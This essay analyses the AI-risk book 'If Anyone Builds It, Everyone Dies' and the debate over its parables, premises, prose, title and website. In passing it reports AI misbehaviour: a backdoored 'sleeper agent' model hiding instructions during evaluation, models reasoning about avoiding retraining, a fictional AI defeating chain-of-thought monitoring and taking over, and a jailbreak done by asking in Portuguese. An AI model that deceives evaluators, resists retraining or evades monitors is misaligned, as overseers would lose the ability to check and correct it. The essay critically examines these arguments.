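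The parable makes the first two premises very easy to accept. The authors give premise 3 one sentence after the story, writing that powerful AIs "will not be born with preferences much like ours". They argue for premise 4 in the rest of the chapter and on the companion website, where *Resources for Chapter 5* puts the case in two claims, that humans aren't the most efficient solution to almost any problem and that an AI is unlikely to care about humans even a small amount.

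The conclusion doesn't follow from premise 2 alone. A commenter in the *IABIED misc discussion thread* calls the leap from one to the other the "random potshot" fallacy, because it treats every possible mind as equally likely. The book's comparison with a lottery ticket encourages this mistake, since a lottery does draw at random. *Counting arguments and AI* uses the example of autocorrect, which has too many possible corrections to check and doesn't work by checking them all. Nearly all of those corrections would be wrong, but that is no reason to expect the one on the screen to be wrong. If one preference in a million were good for people, a random draw would find it one time in a million. Training is not a random draw, and the dispute is about how much better it does than one.

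Another commenter in the thread thinks an argument for doom must also assume that the AI resists correction, deceives its makers, or improves too quickly for them to correct it. None of these appears in the bird story.

### The same conclusion, argued directly

MIRI's *The Problem* (2025) reaches the same conclusion as the book by much the same steps, but without parables. MIRI published the essay on its website in February and on LessWrong on August 5, the month before the book came out. In a headnote, MIRI describes the essay as independent of the book.

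MIRI supplies most of what the bird parable leaves out. On premise 3, it argues that developers can observe and reward what an AI does but have no way to give it a particular goal or check that it has that goal. An AI could give its makers the answers they want on an ethics test without holding the values those answers express. Good behavior in a weak AI also wouldn't show how a strong one would behave, just as watching someone play a board game wouldn't show whether they would abuse real power. MIRI also cites a January 2024 experiment, *Sleeper Agents*, in which the AI company Anthropic trained a model with secret instructions that the model kept hidden during evaluation.

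For premise 4, MIRI gives much the same reasons as Kelsey Piper does. An indifferent AI would use up what people need to live, produce too much heat, and remove anyone who might build a rival.

*The Problem* states its premises explicitly, so a critic can go straight to a weak one, while a critic of the bird story first has to work out what it claims. In the comments on the essay's LessWrong version, a reader objected to the claim that once AI can do a task, it vastly outstrips people at that task almost immediately. The reader thought this was false for chess, Go and recognizing a dog in a picture. Someone defending the essay's main point agreed that the sentence was "decidedly hyperbolic".

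MIRI lists "overreliance on analogies" among the common errors people make about AI, and says they should model AI "on its own terms". But the same essay compares AI with a chess program, a tiger, evolved humans, and the horses that people turned into glue after the invention of the car. Most of these comparisons come after MIRI has given its reason in plain words, so a reader who rejects a comparison can still assess the reason.

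The philosopher Leonard Dung had a similar aim. In *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI*, he complains that warnings about extreme risk have typically come without systematic arguments, and argues from four stated premises that AI will permanently disempower humanity by 2100. One premise is that someone will build such an AI if it can be built, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares make their conclusion conditional on someone building it.

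The parable mainly lets readers experience indifference for themselves. They discover that they don't care about the stones, just as MIRI says an AI wouldn't care about people. This weakens the common but bad inference that any intelligent mind would protect happiness because happiness so obviously matters.

### Extended metaphor or theory?

Barnett and colleagues think the book offers little argument or evidence beyond its stories. They say it is hard to reply to something that is "more of an extended metaphor than an argument", and that the book neither lays out its premises clearly nor offers a theory that data could refute. In Chapter 4, which contains the main argument for misalignment, they found 800 words of alien dialogue, 1,400 words on Mink, and "effectively zero empirical research" showing that current methods produce alien motives.

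They agree that it would be unreasonable to ask for evidence from a hostile superintelligence. They ask instead for a theory of training that also makes predictions about existing AI systems. They call a theory that predicts only what future superintelligent AIs will do "functionally unfalsifiable".

Their main example is the friendliness of chatbots. Yudkowsky and Soares say that this is poor evidence about what an AI wants, because companies trained the chatbots until they behaved that way. Barnett and colleagues reply that the same reasoning would apply to a coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office. The coworker might be generous or might be planning to poison everyone, but nobody should take the second possibility seriously without specific evidence of a plot. This reply is also an analogy, and its weakness is that people know from long experience that very few coworkers are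 poisoners, but have no experience with AIs that could take over.

They also criticize the comparison between evolution and gradient descent. Natural selection can act only on the genome, which holds very little information compared with a brain and nothing that the animal learns in its lifetime, whereas gradient descent adjusts every weight in the network. They therefore think human learning is a closer parallel, and that it supports the opposite conclusion. A child raised where everyone considers lending money at interest immoral will very probably come to think so too. William MacAskill, a philosopher whose review Johnson quotes, calls the parables "a poor substitute for arguments" and points to further differences between evolution and AI training. Developers can look inside an AI as they shape it, and they are trying to align it, while evolution had no goal.

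This is the right way to attack an analogy, and it seriously weakens the aliens' dialogue about ice cream, but it doesn't establish the opposite conclusion. S.K., who answered the essay paragraph by paragraph on LessWrong, objects that moral teaching often fails, for example about sex outside marriage. A child is also born with social instincts that an AI doesn't inherit. MIRI's tiger learns from rewards too, but it learns only that certain behavior has certain consequences. The dispute is over whether an AI is more like the child or the tiger, and neither comparison can settle that.

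Barnett and colleagues also doubt the claim that engineers will get only one try at aligning a superintelligence. Yudkowsky and Soares divide AI development into a time before the AI could kill everyone and a time after, and argue that any method tested in the first period has to work on the first try in the second. The critics see a long stretch in between, and give Microsoft as an example of something that would be hard to shut down but can't conquer the world. They argue that AIs with intermediate powers would give people time to notice problems and fix them, as OpenAI did between GPT-1 and GPT-5.

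On the book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares answer a related objection with dragons. They write that it wouldn't matter whether enslaved dragons grew up quickly or slowly, because once mature they would "all look at each other and nod and then roast you". Barnett and colleagues reply that dragons don't exist, so nobody knows whether slow growth makes them safer to raise. By Hesse's causal test they are right, because the only causes in the dragon story are the ones its authors put there. The story does support the much weaker claim that slow growth doesn't guarantee safety.

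Barnett and colleagues end by comparing the book's method to theology. In their view, both theorize about ultrapowerful beings that nobody has observed, rely on long chains of abstract reasoning, use allegories instead of definitions, and predict an ending in which everyone is saved or lost.

One reply is that nobody can collect data on a machine that doesn't exist. On the Effective Altruism Forum, a commenter on another user's repost of the essay wrote that many arguments about AI risk are "necessarily logical rather than empirical", because the dangerous behavior may not appear until systems are very capable. S.K. adds that no existing AI could survive without people or take over, so it isn't surprising that none has tried. S.K. also summarizes each chapter in about a sentence and treats Yudkowsky's love of metaphor as an "unfortunate quirk" that makes the arguments look worse than they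 are.

Those short restatements answer part of the charge, since anything reducible to a list of claims is more than a metaphor. The appeal to logic is a weaker answer. An engineer can calculate whether an unbuilt bridge will stand only because other people have tested steel. Similarly, an argument about superintelligence may be structural, but its premise about gradient descent concerns a method that companies use every day, so Chapter 4 could have included experiments on that premise. MIRI cited some relevant ones in its own essay.

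Whether friendly chatbots are evidence of alignment depends on how probable their behavior would be under each theory. Suppose that a well-aligned AI would behave well in 999 conversations out of 1,000, and a misaligned one that had learned to please would do so in 990. One good conversation would then be almost no evidence of alignment, while one bad conversation would multiply the odds of misalignment by ten. So Yudkowsky and Soares can give weight to bad behavior and mostly ignore good behavior without contradicting themselves. But a thousand good conversations in a row would favor alignment by about 8,500 to 1, if each were an independent test. They wouldn't be independent if a misaligned AI behaved well because it was still too weak to gain from doing anything else. Barnett and colleagues are right that this assumption keeps a great deal of evidence from counting against the theory,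 though it might be true, as S.K. says.

### A djinn in reply

Andrew Miller's *Book Review* (2025), published in the newsletter Changing Lanes, answers the book with its own parable. An adventurer finds a brass vessel containing a djinn that could end wars and cure plagues. A sage warns that the djinn would grant these wishes and then destroy everyone, because learning to grant them would lead it to form its own intentions. The adventurer suggests wording the wishes carefully, testing the djinn with small requests, or using other djinn to restrain it, but the sage keeps interrupting to insist that the outcome is certain. When the adventurer finally asks why the djinn must want anything at all, since "A key opens a lock without desiring to open it," the sage only repeats that everyone dies.

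Philosophers also challenge one another's thought experiments by retelling them. Frank Jackson imagined Mary, a scientist who knows every physical fact about color but has only ever seen black, white and gray. He thought she would learn something new when she saw a red tomato, and concluded that experience involves more than physical facts. Daniel Dennett retold the story with a bright blue banana. In his version, Mary knows at once that someone is tricking her, so she learns nothing new and Jackson's conclusion doesn't follow. A story can't settle a question when two versions of it are about equally convincing and support opposite conclusions.

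The doubter in the book's parables is usually the fool. Miller instead gives the doubter the good lines and makes the expert evasive, which is just as easy. Johnson complains more generally that an author can twist a story "in myriad ways to prove different points".

Miller then argues the point in prose. He counts about 2,500 words in chapter 3, which has to show that a generally capable AI will come to want things. Its example is a robotaxi. A list of turns from city hall to the airport would work only in Toronto, so engineers who want a taxi for any city must train it to build a map and plan its own route. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that this kind of flexibility comes with something like wanting. Miller replies that the taxi finds a way around a closed road for the same reason that a chess program defends its queen, and that both can be explained without mentioning desire.

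The book's use of parables makes the objection more interesting, because every character in a parable wants something. The gods want to win and the birds want correct nests. After several chapters with them, a reader may overlook the need to argue that an AI would want anything.

MIRI's *The Problem* gives a better answer than the sage does. It defines goal-oriented behavior as persistently changing the world in ways that lead to a specific long-term outcome, which requires no feelings. The chess program Stockfish behaves this way, and it beats people whether or not it wants to win. Miller can still ask why such a system would resist being switched off, since chess programs don't. MIRI replies that a system with long-term goals would treat a shutdown as an obstacle. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be* grants that the worry about alien motives has "real force" but doubts that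 engineers have to build systems that pursue long-term goals so relentlessly.

When Miller later reposted the review, he added that an experiment by Anthropic had partly changed his mind. Researchers asked models to grade transcripts and told them that a negative judgment would lead to punishment for the transcript's author. The models judged about 74% of the transcripts positively. When they graded the same transcripts with no memory of the earlier round, and were told that positive judgments would lead to punishment, they judged only 3% positively. Miller wrote that this was "not yet a goal, but it's a gesture toward one". He had found the premise unproved in the book and moved toward it because of an experiment, so evidence from existing systems can bear on at least one part of the theory.

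### How detail misleads

Sable raises a different problem, because a long story combines many claims that must all be true, and the probability that two things both happen can never be higher than the probability of either one alone. People often judge otherwise, an error that the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman named the conjunction fallacy in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983). They described a woman called Linda, who had studied philosophy and cared deeply about discrimination, and asked students whether she was more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller active in the feminist movement. About 85% picked the feminist bank teller, although every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller.

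Another of their experiments is closer to Sable. In 1982 they asked one group of professional forecasters to estimate the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations the following year. The average estimate was 0.14%. Another group estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the same break with the United States would then follow. Their average was 0.47%, more than three times as high, even though the invasion and the break together can't be more likely than the break alone. The break was easier to believe when the invasion gave a reason for it.

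Sable's disease may work on readers in the same way. Someone who doubts that humanity would ever hand its computers to an AI may find it believable once the story includes a cancer epidemic that only AI can treat. Tversky and Kahneman also found that people made the error much less often when a question asked how many people out of a hundred fitted each description. A reader of Part II might similarly ask in how many futures out of a hundred the epidemic happens.

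If five independent steps each have an 80% chance of happening, the chance that all five happen is about 33%. Miller applies this sort of reasoning to the book's argument as well as its story. He identifies five premises that must all be true: AIs develop preferences, the preferences conflict with human values, the AIs act on them by eliminating people, they succeed, and people can't learn to prevent this by trial and error. MIRI's leaders put the chance of extinction above 90% if governments take no strong action soon. To reach 90% from five independent premises, a reader would need to be about 98% sure of each.

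Yudkowsky and Soares defend Sable on the grounds that many other routes lead to the same end. If there were ten independent routes, each with a 33% chance of working, the chance that at least one worked would be about 98%. MIRI argues in *The Problem* that an AI could attempt several kinds of takeover at once and would need only one to succeed.

But the routes aren't independent, because they all start with an AI that wants something incompatible with human survival. If that shared step has an 80% chance, no number of routes can raise the total probability above 80%, and with two such steps the limit is 64%. The routes may also fail together, because a company that catches its AI stealing money might shut it down before it tries anything else. All the routes share four of Miller's five premises, the exception being that the AIs succeed. Having many routes makes Sable's particular plot unimportant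 and is a reason to think that an AI which tried to take over would succeed, but it doesn't support the premise that the AI would try.

The 33% also depends on the steps being independent. A very capable AI that completes one step is more likely to complete the next, so the chance of all five could be as high as 80%. Yudkowsky has warned about this mistake, which he calls the "multiple-stage fallacy". His example was a 2015 forecast by Nate Silver, who listed six hurdles between Donald Trump and the Republican nomination, put the chance of clearing each at 50%, and arrived at about 2%. Yudkowsky objected that people who multiply like this forget to raise the later probabilities to reflect success at the earlier steps. They also tend to list only the ways an event could fail. The objection is fair, but meeting it requires estimating the probability of each step given the ones before it, and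 the book doesn't give any of these estimates.

### Yudkowsky's own warnings

In 2007 Yudkowsky wrote two essays whose arguments could be applied to Part II. In *Burdensome Details*, he discussed the forecasters and Poland, and warned that extra detail can make a story sound more plausible while making it less probable. He wanted people to feel each added detail as a burden that needs to be justified.

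*The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* is about people who begin a discussion of AI with *The Terminator* or *The Matrix*. Yudkowsky argued that even the most careful science fiction writers are storytellers first, and that a good story has different requirements from a good forecast, which has to spread probability over many outcomes instead of choosing one. A film can do harm even if nobody believes it, because people start from its scenario and adjust too little, and they never bring up possibilities that no film has shown.

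The book follows some of this advice, since Yudkowsky and Soares present only the ending as a prediction and leave the proof to Part I. But a disclaimer doesn't remove the effect that the second essay describes, which *The Terminator* has even on viewers who know it is fiction. Yudkowsky and Soares want some of that effect, since they chose a single detailed path partly to make the danger feel real. They also slowed Sable down to make the story believable, which was a storytelling choice rather than a forecast.

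The Sable story can legitimately change the mind of someone who thought an AI takeover was impossible or couldn't see how a program would get money and helpers. Anyone else who followed Yudkowsky's 2007 advice would finish Part II with the same estimate of the danger they had at the end of Part I.

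## How much technical detail did the book leave out, and is its language plain?

Because the book's argument depends on Part I, it matters which technical claims Yudkowsky and Soares explain there, which they only mention, and which they leave out.

The book explains training most fully. Chapter 2 describes gradient descent and how this simple process can produce flexible abilities, according to *Grown, Not Crafted*, a page on the book's companion website. The explanation convinces even some readers who reject the book's conclusion. *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing*, a review in Understanding AI, accepts the argument of the first four chapters, that designers can't make AI models reliably put human values first.

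The book also describes odd behavior in real systems. A language model reads and writes in *tokens*, chunks of text that are often a word or part of a word. One token in some of OpenAI's older models was "SolidGoldMagikarp", a Reddit username. When users asked a model to repeat it, the model might answer with an unrelated word such as "distribute". The likely cause is that the name was common in the text OpenAI used to choose its tokens but rare in the text it used for training, so gradient descent had hardly adjusted how the model handled that token. Readers can see from this, without any mathematics, that a machine fluent in English may be very unlike a person underneath. Another example is Truth Terminal, a chatbot whose posts on X attracted gifts of cryptocurrency. jdp, in *jdp reviews IABIED*, thinks such cases make the book somewhat less abstract.

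The book also uses a concrete example to show the weakness of safety training. In late 2022, companies trained chatbots to refuse requests for methamphetamine recipes, but they did this training in English. In 2024, users could still get forbidden answers by asking in Portuguese.

The book explains other terms much less. Transformer's reviewer complains that it mentions chains of thought and distillation without explaining them adequately. A chain of thought is text in which a model works through a problem before it answers, and distillation means training one model on the output of another. In the Sable story, Yudkowsky and Soares say that Sable reasons in lists of 16,384 numbers instead of words, but a reader who doesn't know that companies check on their models by reading chains of thought may not realize that Galvanic has lost this way of checking on Sable.

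The same reviewer thinks five pages on how nuclear reactors work and why Chernobyl happened is far too long. The book uses the reactor as an example of a technology that engineers have to get right the first time.

Some of what the book leaves out would have helped its case. jdp misses the research of METR, which measures how long a task an AI can complete and has found that length growing roughly exponentially, but allows that the book may have gone to press too early to include it. *The title is reasonable*, an essay on LessWrong, points to another omission, the workshops MIRI once held on how to build an AI that lets people correct its mistakes. The mathematicians who came, one of them a gold medalist at the International Mathematical Olympiad, did not find a really good idea. The essayist thinks even a brief mention would have helped readers who wonder "why are these guys so damn confident?"

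Collier points out an omission that helps the authors' case. They use "Sydney", the Microsoft chatbot that threatened a reporter, as an example of an AI developing in a strange way, but never mention that companies have since learned to prevent most such behavior. She doubts the fixes will work on much more capable systems, but thinks readers should have been told about them.

She also questions how much the explanation of training contributes to the argument. The authors argue that AIs will have alien values because they are grown. But Yudkowsky had already reached that conclusion in 2006, when he expected programmers to craft AIs by hand, because he thought an AI's values would change drastically as it made itself smarter. If that is still a reason for his confidence, the technical material that readers learn best is only part of what convinced him.

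Kelsey Piper of The Argument says the authors rely throughout on two more premises that they barely defend. One is that nobody will soon be able to build a superintelligence that answers questions honestly and has no long-term goals of its own. The other is that waiting for more warning signs makes no sense. She thinks most intelligent disagreement with the book is about the first premise, because people who are calm about superintelligence mostly imagine a much better ChatGPT.

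### Two sentences on fast takeoff

Collier's main criticism is that the authors never justify *fast takeoff*, a rapid jump in AI ability from below the human level to far above it. Collier writes that the idea gets two sentences in the introduction. In MIRI's older writing, the jump came from a feedback loop called an *intelligence explosion*, in which an AI that is good at AI research builds a better AI, which does the research faster and builds a better one still.

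She thinks the argument fails without it, because the claim that humanity gets only "one shot" at aligning a superintelligence assumes that today's AIs are too unlike a superintelligence for anyone to learn much from them. She thinks engineers can learn from their mistakes if AI improves gradually. She adds that recent progress has been fast but fairly predictable. Yudkowsky once expected AIs to spend almost no time between the level of a village idiot and that of Einstein, but they have spent years there.

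Her count is slightly off. *Yudkowsky and Soares' Book Is Empty* (Davies, 2025) quotes a passage on page 27 where Yudkowsky and Soares describe the feedback loop, name it, and call it "a possibility and indeed an expectation", but they give little reason to believe the prediction.

Yudkowsky replied to an early version of the review that his arguments do not depend on fast takeoff. *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes the same point. It describes a fast takeoff as fairly likely, but says the argument need only assume that AIs will keep getting better at predicting and steering the world until they surpass people, and that "it doesn't matter much whether that happens quickly or slowly."

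Max Harms, who works at MIRI, defends this reply in *Contra Collier on IABIED*. He finds that only one of the book's main premises, that humanity gets only one shot, might seem to depend on how fast AI progresses. He compares the situation to deflecting an asteroid that astronomers have noticed late. People already have spacecraft and relevant experience, but they still get one attempt, because a miss kills everyone. Slow progress would let engineers practice on easier problems, but they still wouldn't get a second try at the hard one.

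Harms is right that an attempt can be final even when people have prepared for it. But well-prepared people might deflect the asteroid, and Yudkowsky and Soares say that everyone will die. In a LessWrong discussion of Harms's essay, Collier made certainty her main point. She agreed that she had overstated the book's premise, and said it needs a "pretty radical discontinuity" between the first dangerous AI and the systems before it. She thinks gradual progress gives people a decent chance of survival, and that Yudkowsky and Soares had committed themselves to showing there was none. She also doubted that every misaligned superintelligence could take over the world. Biologists had told her that the bioengineering in such stories would need many slow experiments, however clever the AI was.

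Collier cited Sable as evidence because it thinks for one night and forms a plan its makers can't stop. Another commenter pointed out that Yudkowsky and Soares deny that Sable's thoughts are new. They write that models in 2024 had already reasoned about how to avoid retraining, and on this reading Sable is just better at acting on such thoughts. A third commenter noted that Sable's way of thinking still changes enough on page 123 to defeat Galvanic's monitoring. So in the story, a modest improvement in ability causes safety to fail suddenly.

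Physics has examples of this, and the authors use one on the website. In a nuclear chain reaction, each neutron leads on average to *k* new ones, so a million neutrons become a million times *k*ⁿ after *n* generations. After a thousand generations, about 43 neutrons are left if *k* is 0.99, and there are about 21 billion if *k* is 1.01. Nothing special happens to the uranium between those two values. The book's pages on reactors are therefore more relevant to the disputed premise than Transformer's reviewer allows, though they can't show that AI has such a threshold or where it would be.

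Yudkowsky is right that the argument doesn't need fast takeoff, because a misaligned superintelligence could still kill everyone if progress were slow. But to conclude that it would, he must also assume that what people learn from weaker AIs won't be enough to prevent this, and Collier is right that he hasn't defended that assumption. Buck Shlegeris, who runs the safety group Redwood Research, makes a similar point in *I enjoyed most of IABIED*. He writes that by the time someone builds a superintelligence, researchers may have worked with powerful AIs for years and seen many of them misbehave. Yudkowsky and Soares believe that this would not change the outcome, but Shlegeris finds almost nothing about it in the book.

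Researchers could test the missing premise by taking the safety methods that work on one generation of AI and applying them, unchanged, to more capable ones. If the methods got worse gradually, engineers would see trouble coming and could repair them. If the methods worked well and then suddenly failed in some new way, "one shot" would be a fair description even of slow progress. The test wouldn't work if an AI too weak to take over behaved well until it could win, which Harms thinks is possible. Friendly chatbots are such weak evidence for the same reason. To tell the theories apart, researchers would then have to find out what the AI wanted.

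The Portuguese loophole is evidence of this kind, and it favors Yudkowsky and Soares. Collier answers that supervision has also worked many times. She objects more strongly to their description of the contest, which gives the AI "deep capabilities" and humans "shallow tricks." She says that the deep thing of course beats the shallow one, but that this is "just a decision about how to use adjectives."

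### What alchemists wrote

Chapter 11 discusses AI developers' plans, such as making an AI care about truth or having AI solve the alignment problem. The book compares the way developers talk about these plans to alchemists proclaiming "grand philosophical principles about how to turn lead into gold", and says that engineers who respect a problem don't talk like this.

Collier says in a footnote that this is wrong about alchemists. Early modern alchemy texts are "painfully specific", and Isaac Newton's writing on alchemy sounds much like his writing on physics, with less grand theorizing and more lab notes. One defender of the book suggested that the authors were referring to the alchemists' overconfidence rather than their tone. On this reading, alchemists were overconfident because they knew particular processes but not the general principles behind them. Collier replied that from about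 1400 to 1800 there was no strong distinction between alchemists and natural scientists, who were often the same people, and that as far as she knew the alchemists were no more arrogant than anyone else. She also could not see how they resembled Elon Musk or Sam Altman.

The mistake about alchemists hardly weakens the argument, because the developers' plans are vague whether or not the alchemists' were. The real alchemists might even have made a better comparison. They kept careful records of procedures that sometimes worked, without a theory to explain why, which is close to how the authors describe AI research in chapter 2. But most readers know the alchemist of legend, so the authors' version is easier to follow, though less accurate.

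### The sentences

People who agree about the book's arguments can disagree about its prose. Transformer's reviewer accepts much of the case but calls the writing "unbearably smug and self-satisfied" and full of "torturous sentence structures". The reviewer found the main text interminable, though it is only 233 pages, and thought the "fantasy-novel flourishes" made the authors sound less competent, which is a problem for people who want governments to adopt drastic policies.

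The review's example of a bad clause is "but the researchers could not make it be true, that Sable would get…". Its words are all common, but its construction is awkward because "it" stands for a statement that comes only after the comma. "But the researchers could not make Sable get…" would mean the same thing.

Shlegeris rejects the book's thesis but really liked the writing and "didn't find the sentences torturous at all". He is a fan of Yudkowsky's fiction, though, and he listened to the audiobook, where a good narrator can make an awkward sentence clear. On its page for the book, the British publisher, Penguin, quotes the Times, which says "It is readable. It tells stories well", and David Shariatmadari of the Guardian, who calls the book "as clear as its conclusions are hard to swallow". Publishers choose the lines they quote, but Transformer's reviewer mentions that even some critical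 reviews had called the book "extremely readable".

Readers probably disagree partly because they compare the book to different things. In *IABIED and Memetic Engineering*, a LessWrong writer who knows Yudkowsky's essays well finds that the abrasive tone of a man who thinks he is smarter than his reader is "entirely absent" from the book. A reader used to ordinary popular science may still hear that tone. Collier, for example, detects resentment in the authors' remark that they could have ended chapter 5 after the parable about the birds.

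The LessWrong writer also recalls that Stephen Hawking's editor warned him every equation would halve his sales. Yudkowsky seems to have accepted a similar rule for ideas that need other ideas explained first. One commenter under the essay, drawing on a session Soares held for people who had preordered the book, reports that over several rounds Yudkowsky wrote far too much and Soares cut it to about a third, and that some of the cut material went to the website.

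### What a readability score can measure

In 1948 Rudolf Flesch, a campaigner for plain English, published a formula for how easy a text is to read:

Reading ease = 206.835 − 1.015 × (words ÷ sentences) − 84.6 × (syllables ÷ words)

A higher score means an easier text. Scores from 60 to 70 are usual for plain English, and a score below 30 indicates very difficult prose. The title is one sentence with 6 words and 10 syllables, so the calculation is 206.835 − 6.09 − 141, or about 60. The same formula gives these scores for some related wordings:

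| Text | Words | Syllables | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The clause that Transformer's reviewer dislikes | 13 | 16 | 90 |
| The title | 6 | 10 | 60 |
| The title with "probably" before "dies" | 7 | 13 | 43 |
| The full thesis, as the authors state it in the introduction | 36 | 70 | 6 |

Flesch meant the formula for samples of about a hundred words, and it is unreliable on a text as short as the book's title. Someone who pronounces "everyone" with four syllables would score the title at 46.

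The formula counts syllables and sentence length but ignores grammar, so the clause that a professional editor might cut gets the best score. The title with its words scrambled, "Dies it everyone, builds anyone if", would also score 60. Words of one syllable count as the easiest, but a reader can't understand the title without knowing what "it" is, and a newcomer will take "weights" to mean gym weights. A formula of this kind also can't detect a missing premise. If Yudkowsky and Soares had added a page defending fast takeoff, the book's score would probably have gone down.

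The title is much easier to read than the thesis, mostly because it leaves out part of the claim. It omits the ten-syllable term "artificial superintelligence" and the clauses about current techniques and present understanding.

### Six words

The book's title also has to reach people who will never open the book. *IABIED and Memetic Engineering* estimates that anyone who wants to coordinate millions of people can use only about five words. Here those words must convey that a superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone, no matter who builds it. The book's title does this in six, and even people who mock the book have to repeat its message to identify it. The paper concedes that "it" is ambiguous but says there is no obvious fix, since most of the intended audience wouldn't recognize the abbreviation ASI (artificial superintelligence).

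The writer isn't entirely comfortable with this and asks whether a true slogan is still propaganda if most people will never read the case for it. The writer's best answer is that the authors put as much meaning as they could into the title and attached it to a real argument.

*The title is reasonable* replies to three complaints from people who work on AI risk. Some say the book's authors exaggerated, and the essayist answers that they plainly believe what the title says. Others say the authors are overconfident and will destroy the field's credibility, and the essayist answers that they made no obvious mistake in reasoning. The essayist has the most sympathy for people who dislike seeing the simplest and most extreme view get the attention, and suggests that they argue publicly for their own. The essayist is only about 60% sure that everyone would die, though 80% sure of an unrecoverable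 catastrophe, and proposes "If anyone builds it, everyone loses" as a title that more of the field could have supported.

Neel Nanda, who researches the inner workings of neural networks, was not persuaded. He had not finished the book, but he had the impression that the authors were defending a probability of death above 98%. He thought a figure above 20% would be far easier to defend and enough to support many of the same practical conclusions. Mowshowitz would only add "probably". Collier said she could have agreed with a book called *If Anyone Builds It, There's an Unacceptably High Chance We Might All Die*.

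The authors sometimes use softer words. When Mounk asked him in an interview what the title meant, Soares said that everybody dying was "the most likely outcome". On the website, the authors say the title isn't meant to express complete certainty. They compare it to shouting "Don't drink that! You'll die!" at a friend holding a vial of poison, when nobody would stop to mention the small chance of a miracle cure. Yudkowsky defended the blunt message to Semafor's technology editor, saying "Someone, at some point, just has to say what's actually happening" (Albergotti, 2025, *Researchers give doomsday warning about building AI too fast*).

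The poison comparison justifies leaving out "probably" better than it justifies leaving out the condition about current methods. A shouted warning has to be short, but a book cover has room for the condition in a subtitle. The American subtitle identifies "it" as superhuman AI but omits the condition.

Shlegeris considers this a serious fault. He is sympathetic to the claim with its condition, but says that the authors often state or imply it without the condition. A commenter on *The title is reasonable* called this a "motte and bailey", defending a narrow claim when challenged and returning to a broad one afterward. The narrow claim is that a superintelligence built directly with today's methods and understanding would kill everyone. The broad claim is that everyone will die on the current path unless there is a miracle or a very long pause. The commenter expects huge numbers of AIs to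 do alignment research before anyone builds a superintelligence, and doubts that what they learn would still count as present understanding.

The essayist replied that the authors had clearly set a high bar, and that ordinary research progress would not meet it. But the essayist conceded that people could reasonably disagree about how much would have to change, and added this to the essay.

The title omits the condition that the prediction applies only while AI is poorly understood. A reader who knows only the title can conclude that nobody should ever build superhuman AI. Knowing the condition might also make them want to spend heavily on understanding AI. The essayist points out that if researchers did learn enough and people survived, the thesis would not have been wrong.

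## What does the online supplement add, and does it answer the objections?

Some of the material that reviewers found missing from the printed book is on its companion website. Chapters carry QR codes that link to the site. In a 2026 review for the journal *Family Medicine*, the physician Mark Huntington says the codes are for readers whose appetite the chapter "merely whets".

Each chapter's web page starts with a list of questions that the website skips because the printed chapter covers them. The page then presents common questions, each with its own answer page, and longer background discussions. Most pages end with a link for submitting a new question.

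The lists of skipped questions show that MIRI generally used the book to make its case and the website to reply to people who resist it. MIRI's *Resources for Chapter 1* leaves it to the book to explain what intelligence is and whether machines can have more of it than people. *Resources for Chapter 6* leaves out how an AI inside a computer could threaten anyone, and covers the technologies that an advanced AI might develop. *Resources for Chapter 11* introduces a "grab bag" of alignment ideas and reasons people have given for optimism.

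Readers can't tell which answers Yudkowsky or Soares drafted. The answers use "we" throughout, but one refers to Soares in the third person, recommending "some of Soares's old writing". MIRI names only "Mitch" and "Rob" from the communications team that assembled the site, and also thanks its Technical Governance Team for help with a draft treaty.

Many answers are short. The one on slow AI development has about 220 words and the one on horses about 340. An answer on whether AI will suddenly take off has about 1,450. The draft treaty and its notes come to roughly 20,000 words, a third the length of the book.

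At about 260 words a page, the answers on horses and slow development would together have filled a little over two pages of the book. The takeoff answer would have needed five or six, about the length of the book's discussion of nuclear reactors and Chernobyl. The treaty had to be left out of a short book for general readers, but any one of these answers would have fit.

### Monkeys and horses

Transformer's reviewer wanted to know why, if a powerful species has no use for weaker ones, people keep monkeys around. Under the review, a reader defending the book linked to MIRI's *But we still have horses. Why wouldn't AI keep us around?*

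MIRI replies that people should not hope to fare as horses did. After the car arrived, the horse population fell by more than 80% from its peak around 1910, and a similar fall among people would be the worst thing that has ever happened to them. The fall would have been steeper if someone had invented artificial horses that were cheaper, more affectionate and more fun to ride. The horses that survived were either still useful or had owners who loved them, and people would need one of the same advantages. MIRI thinks people could not stay useful, because a superintelligence could get more out of their matter and energy by rearranging it. Their survival would then depend on the AI caring about them, and MIRI considers it unlikely to care "even a small amount".

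This is a good reply to anyone who finds the survival of horses comforting. But an 80% fall from eight billion would leave 1.6 billion people alive, so the comparison supports a prediction of catastrophe but not the book's title. To conclude that everyone would die, MIRI needs its last claim, which it states on this page without argument. That claim also has to be very strong, because the Earth intercepts less than a billionth of the Sun's light. An AI that could collect the rest would give up very little by sparing the planet, and even a slight concern for people might be enough to make it do so.

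The page also doesn't quite fit the reviewer's question, because most wild monkeys do no work for people and have no owner who loves them. Many are alive because nobody has wanted their forest yet, or because somebody has protected it. The reader who posted the link seems to have noticed this mismatch, and added that the side effects of human activity endanger more than half of primate species. The reader thinks humanity has never valued monkeys more than the lumber and farmland it could get by destroying their habitats.

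That is a better answer than the one about horses. On this account, monkeys have survived because what people have wanted so far is limited, and an AI that wanted more would leave less. The reviewer could still point out that people spend money on protecting monkeys. That kindness is an unplanned result of natural selection, so the unplanned drives a process produces can include some kindness.

*Resources for Chapter 5* lists "Why wouldn't AI just leave us alone?" among the questions it skips because the printed chapter answers them, so readers have to go back to the book for MIRI's view. Transformer's reviewer had read that chapter and was not satisfied with its answer.

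### Dragons and slow progress

The website's best-known answer to the hope that gradual progress will make AI safer is a story about dragons that roast their owners once they mature, however slowly they grew. Barnett and colleagues dismiss the story and offer their own invented case, in which people use genetic engineering to make each generation smarter than the last. The enhanced humans would eventually be able to defeat everyone else. Barnett and colleagues argue that people would still get more than one try at making this safe, because they could watch each generation and correct problems before the next.

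Each story presupposes an answer to the question in dispute. The dragons resent their owners all along, and nothing the owners do while the dragons are small makes any difference. The enhanced humans start out with human motives, and the people in charge can learn from what goes wrong. A reader will prefer the story about enhanced humans if they think training gives an AI roughly the motives its makers want, and the dragon story if they doubt it.

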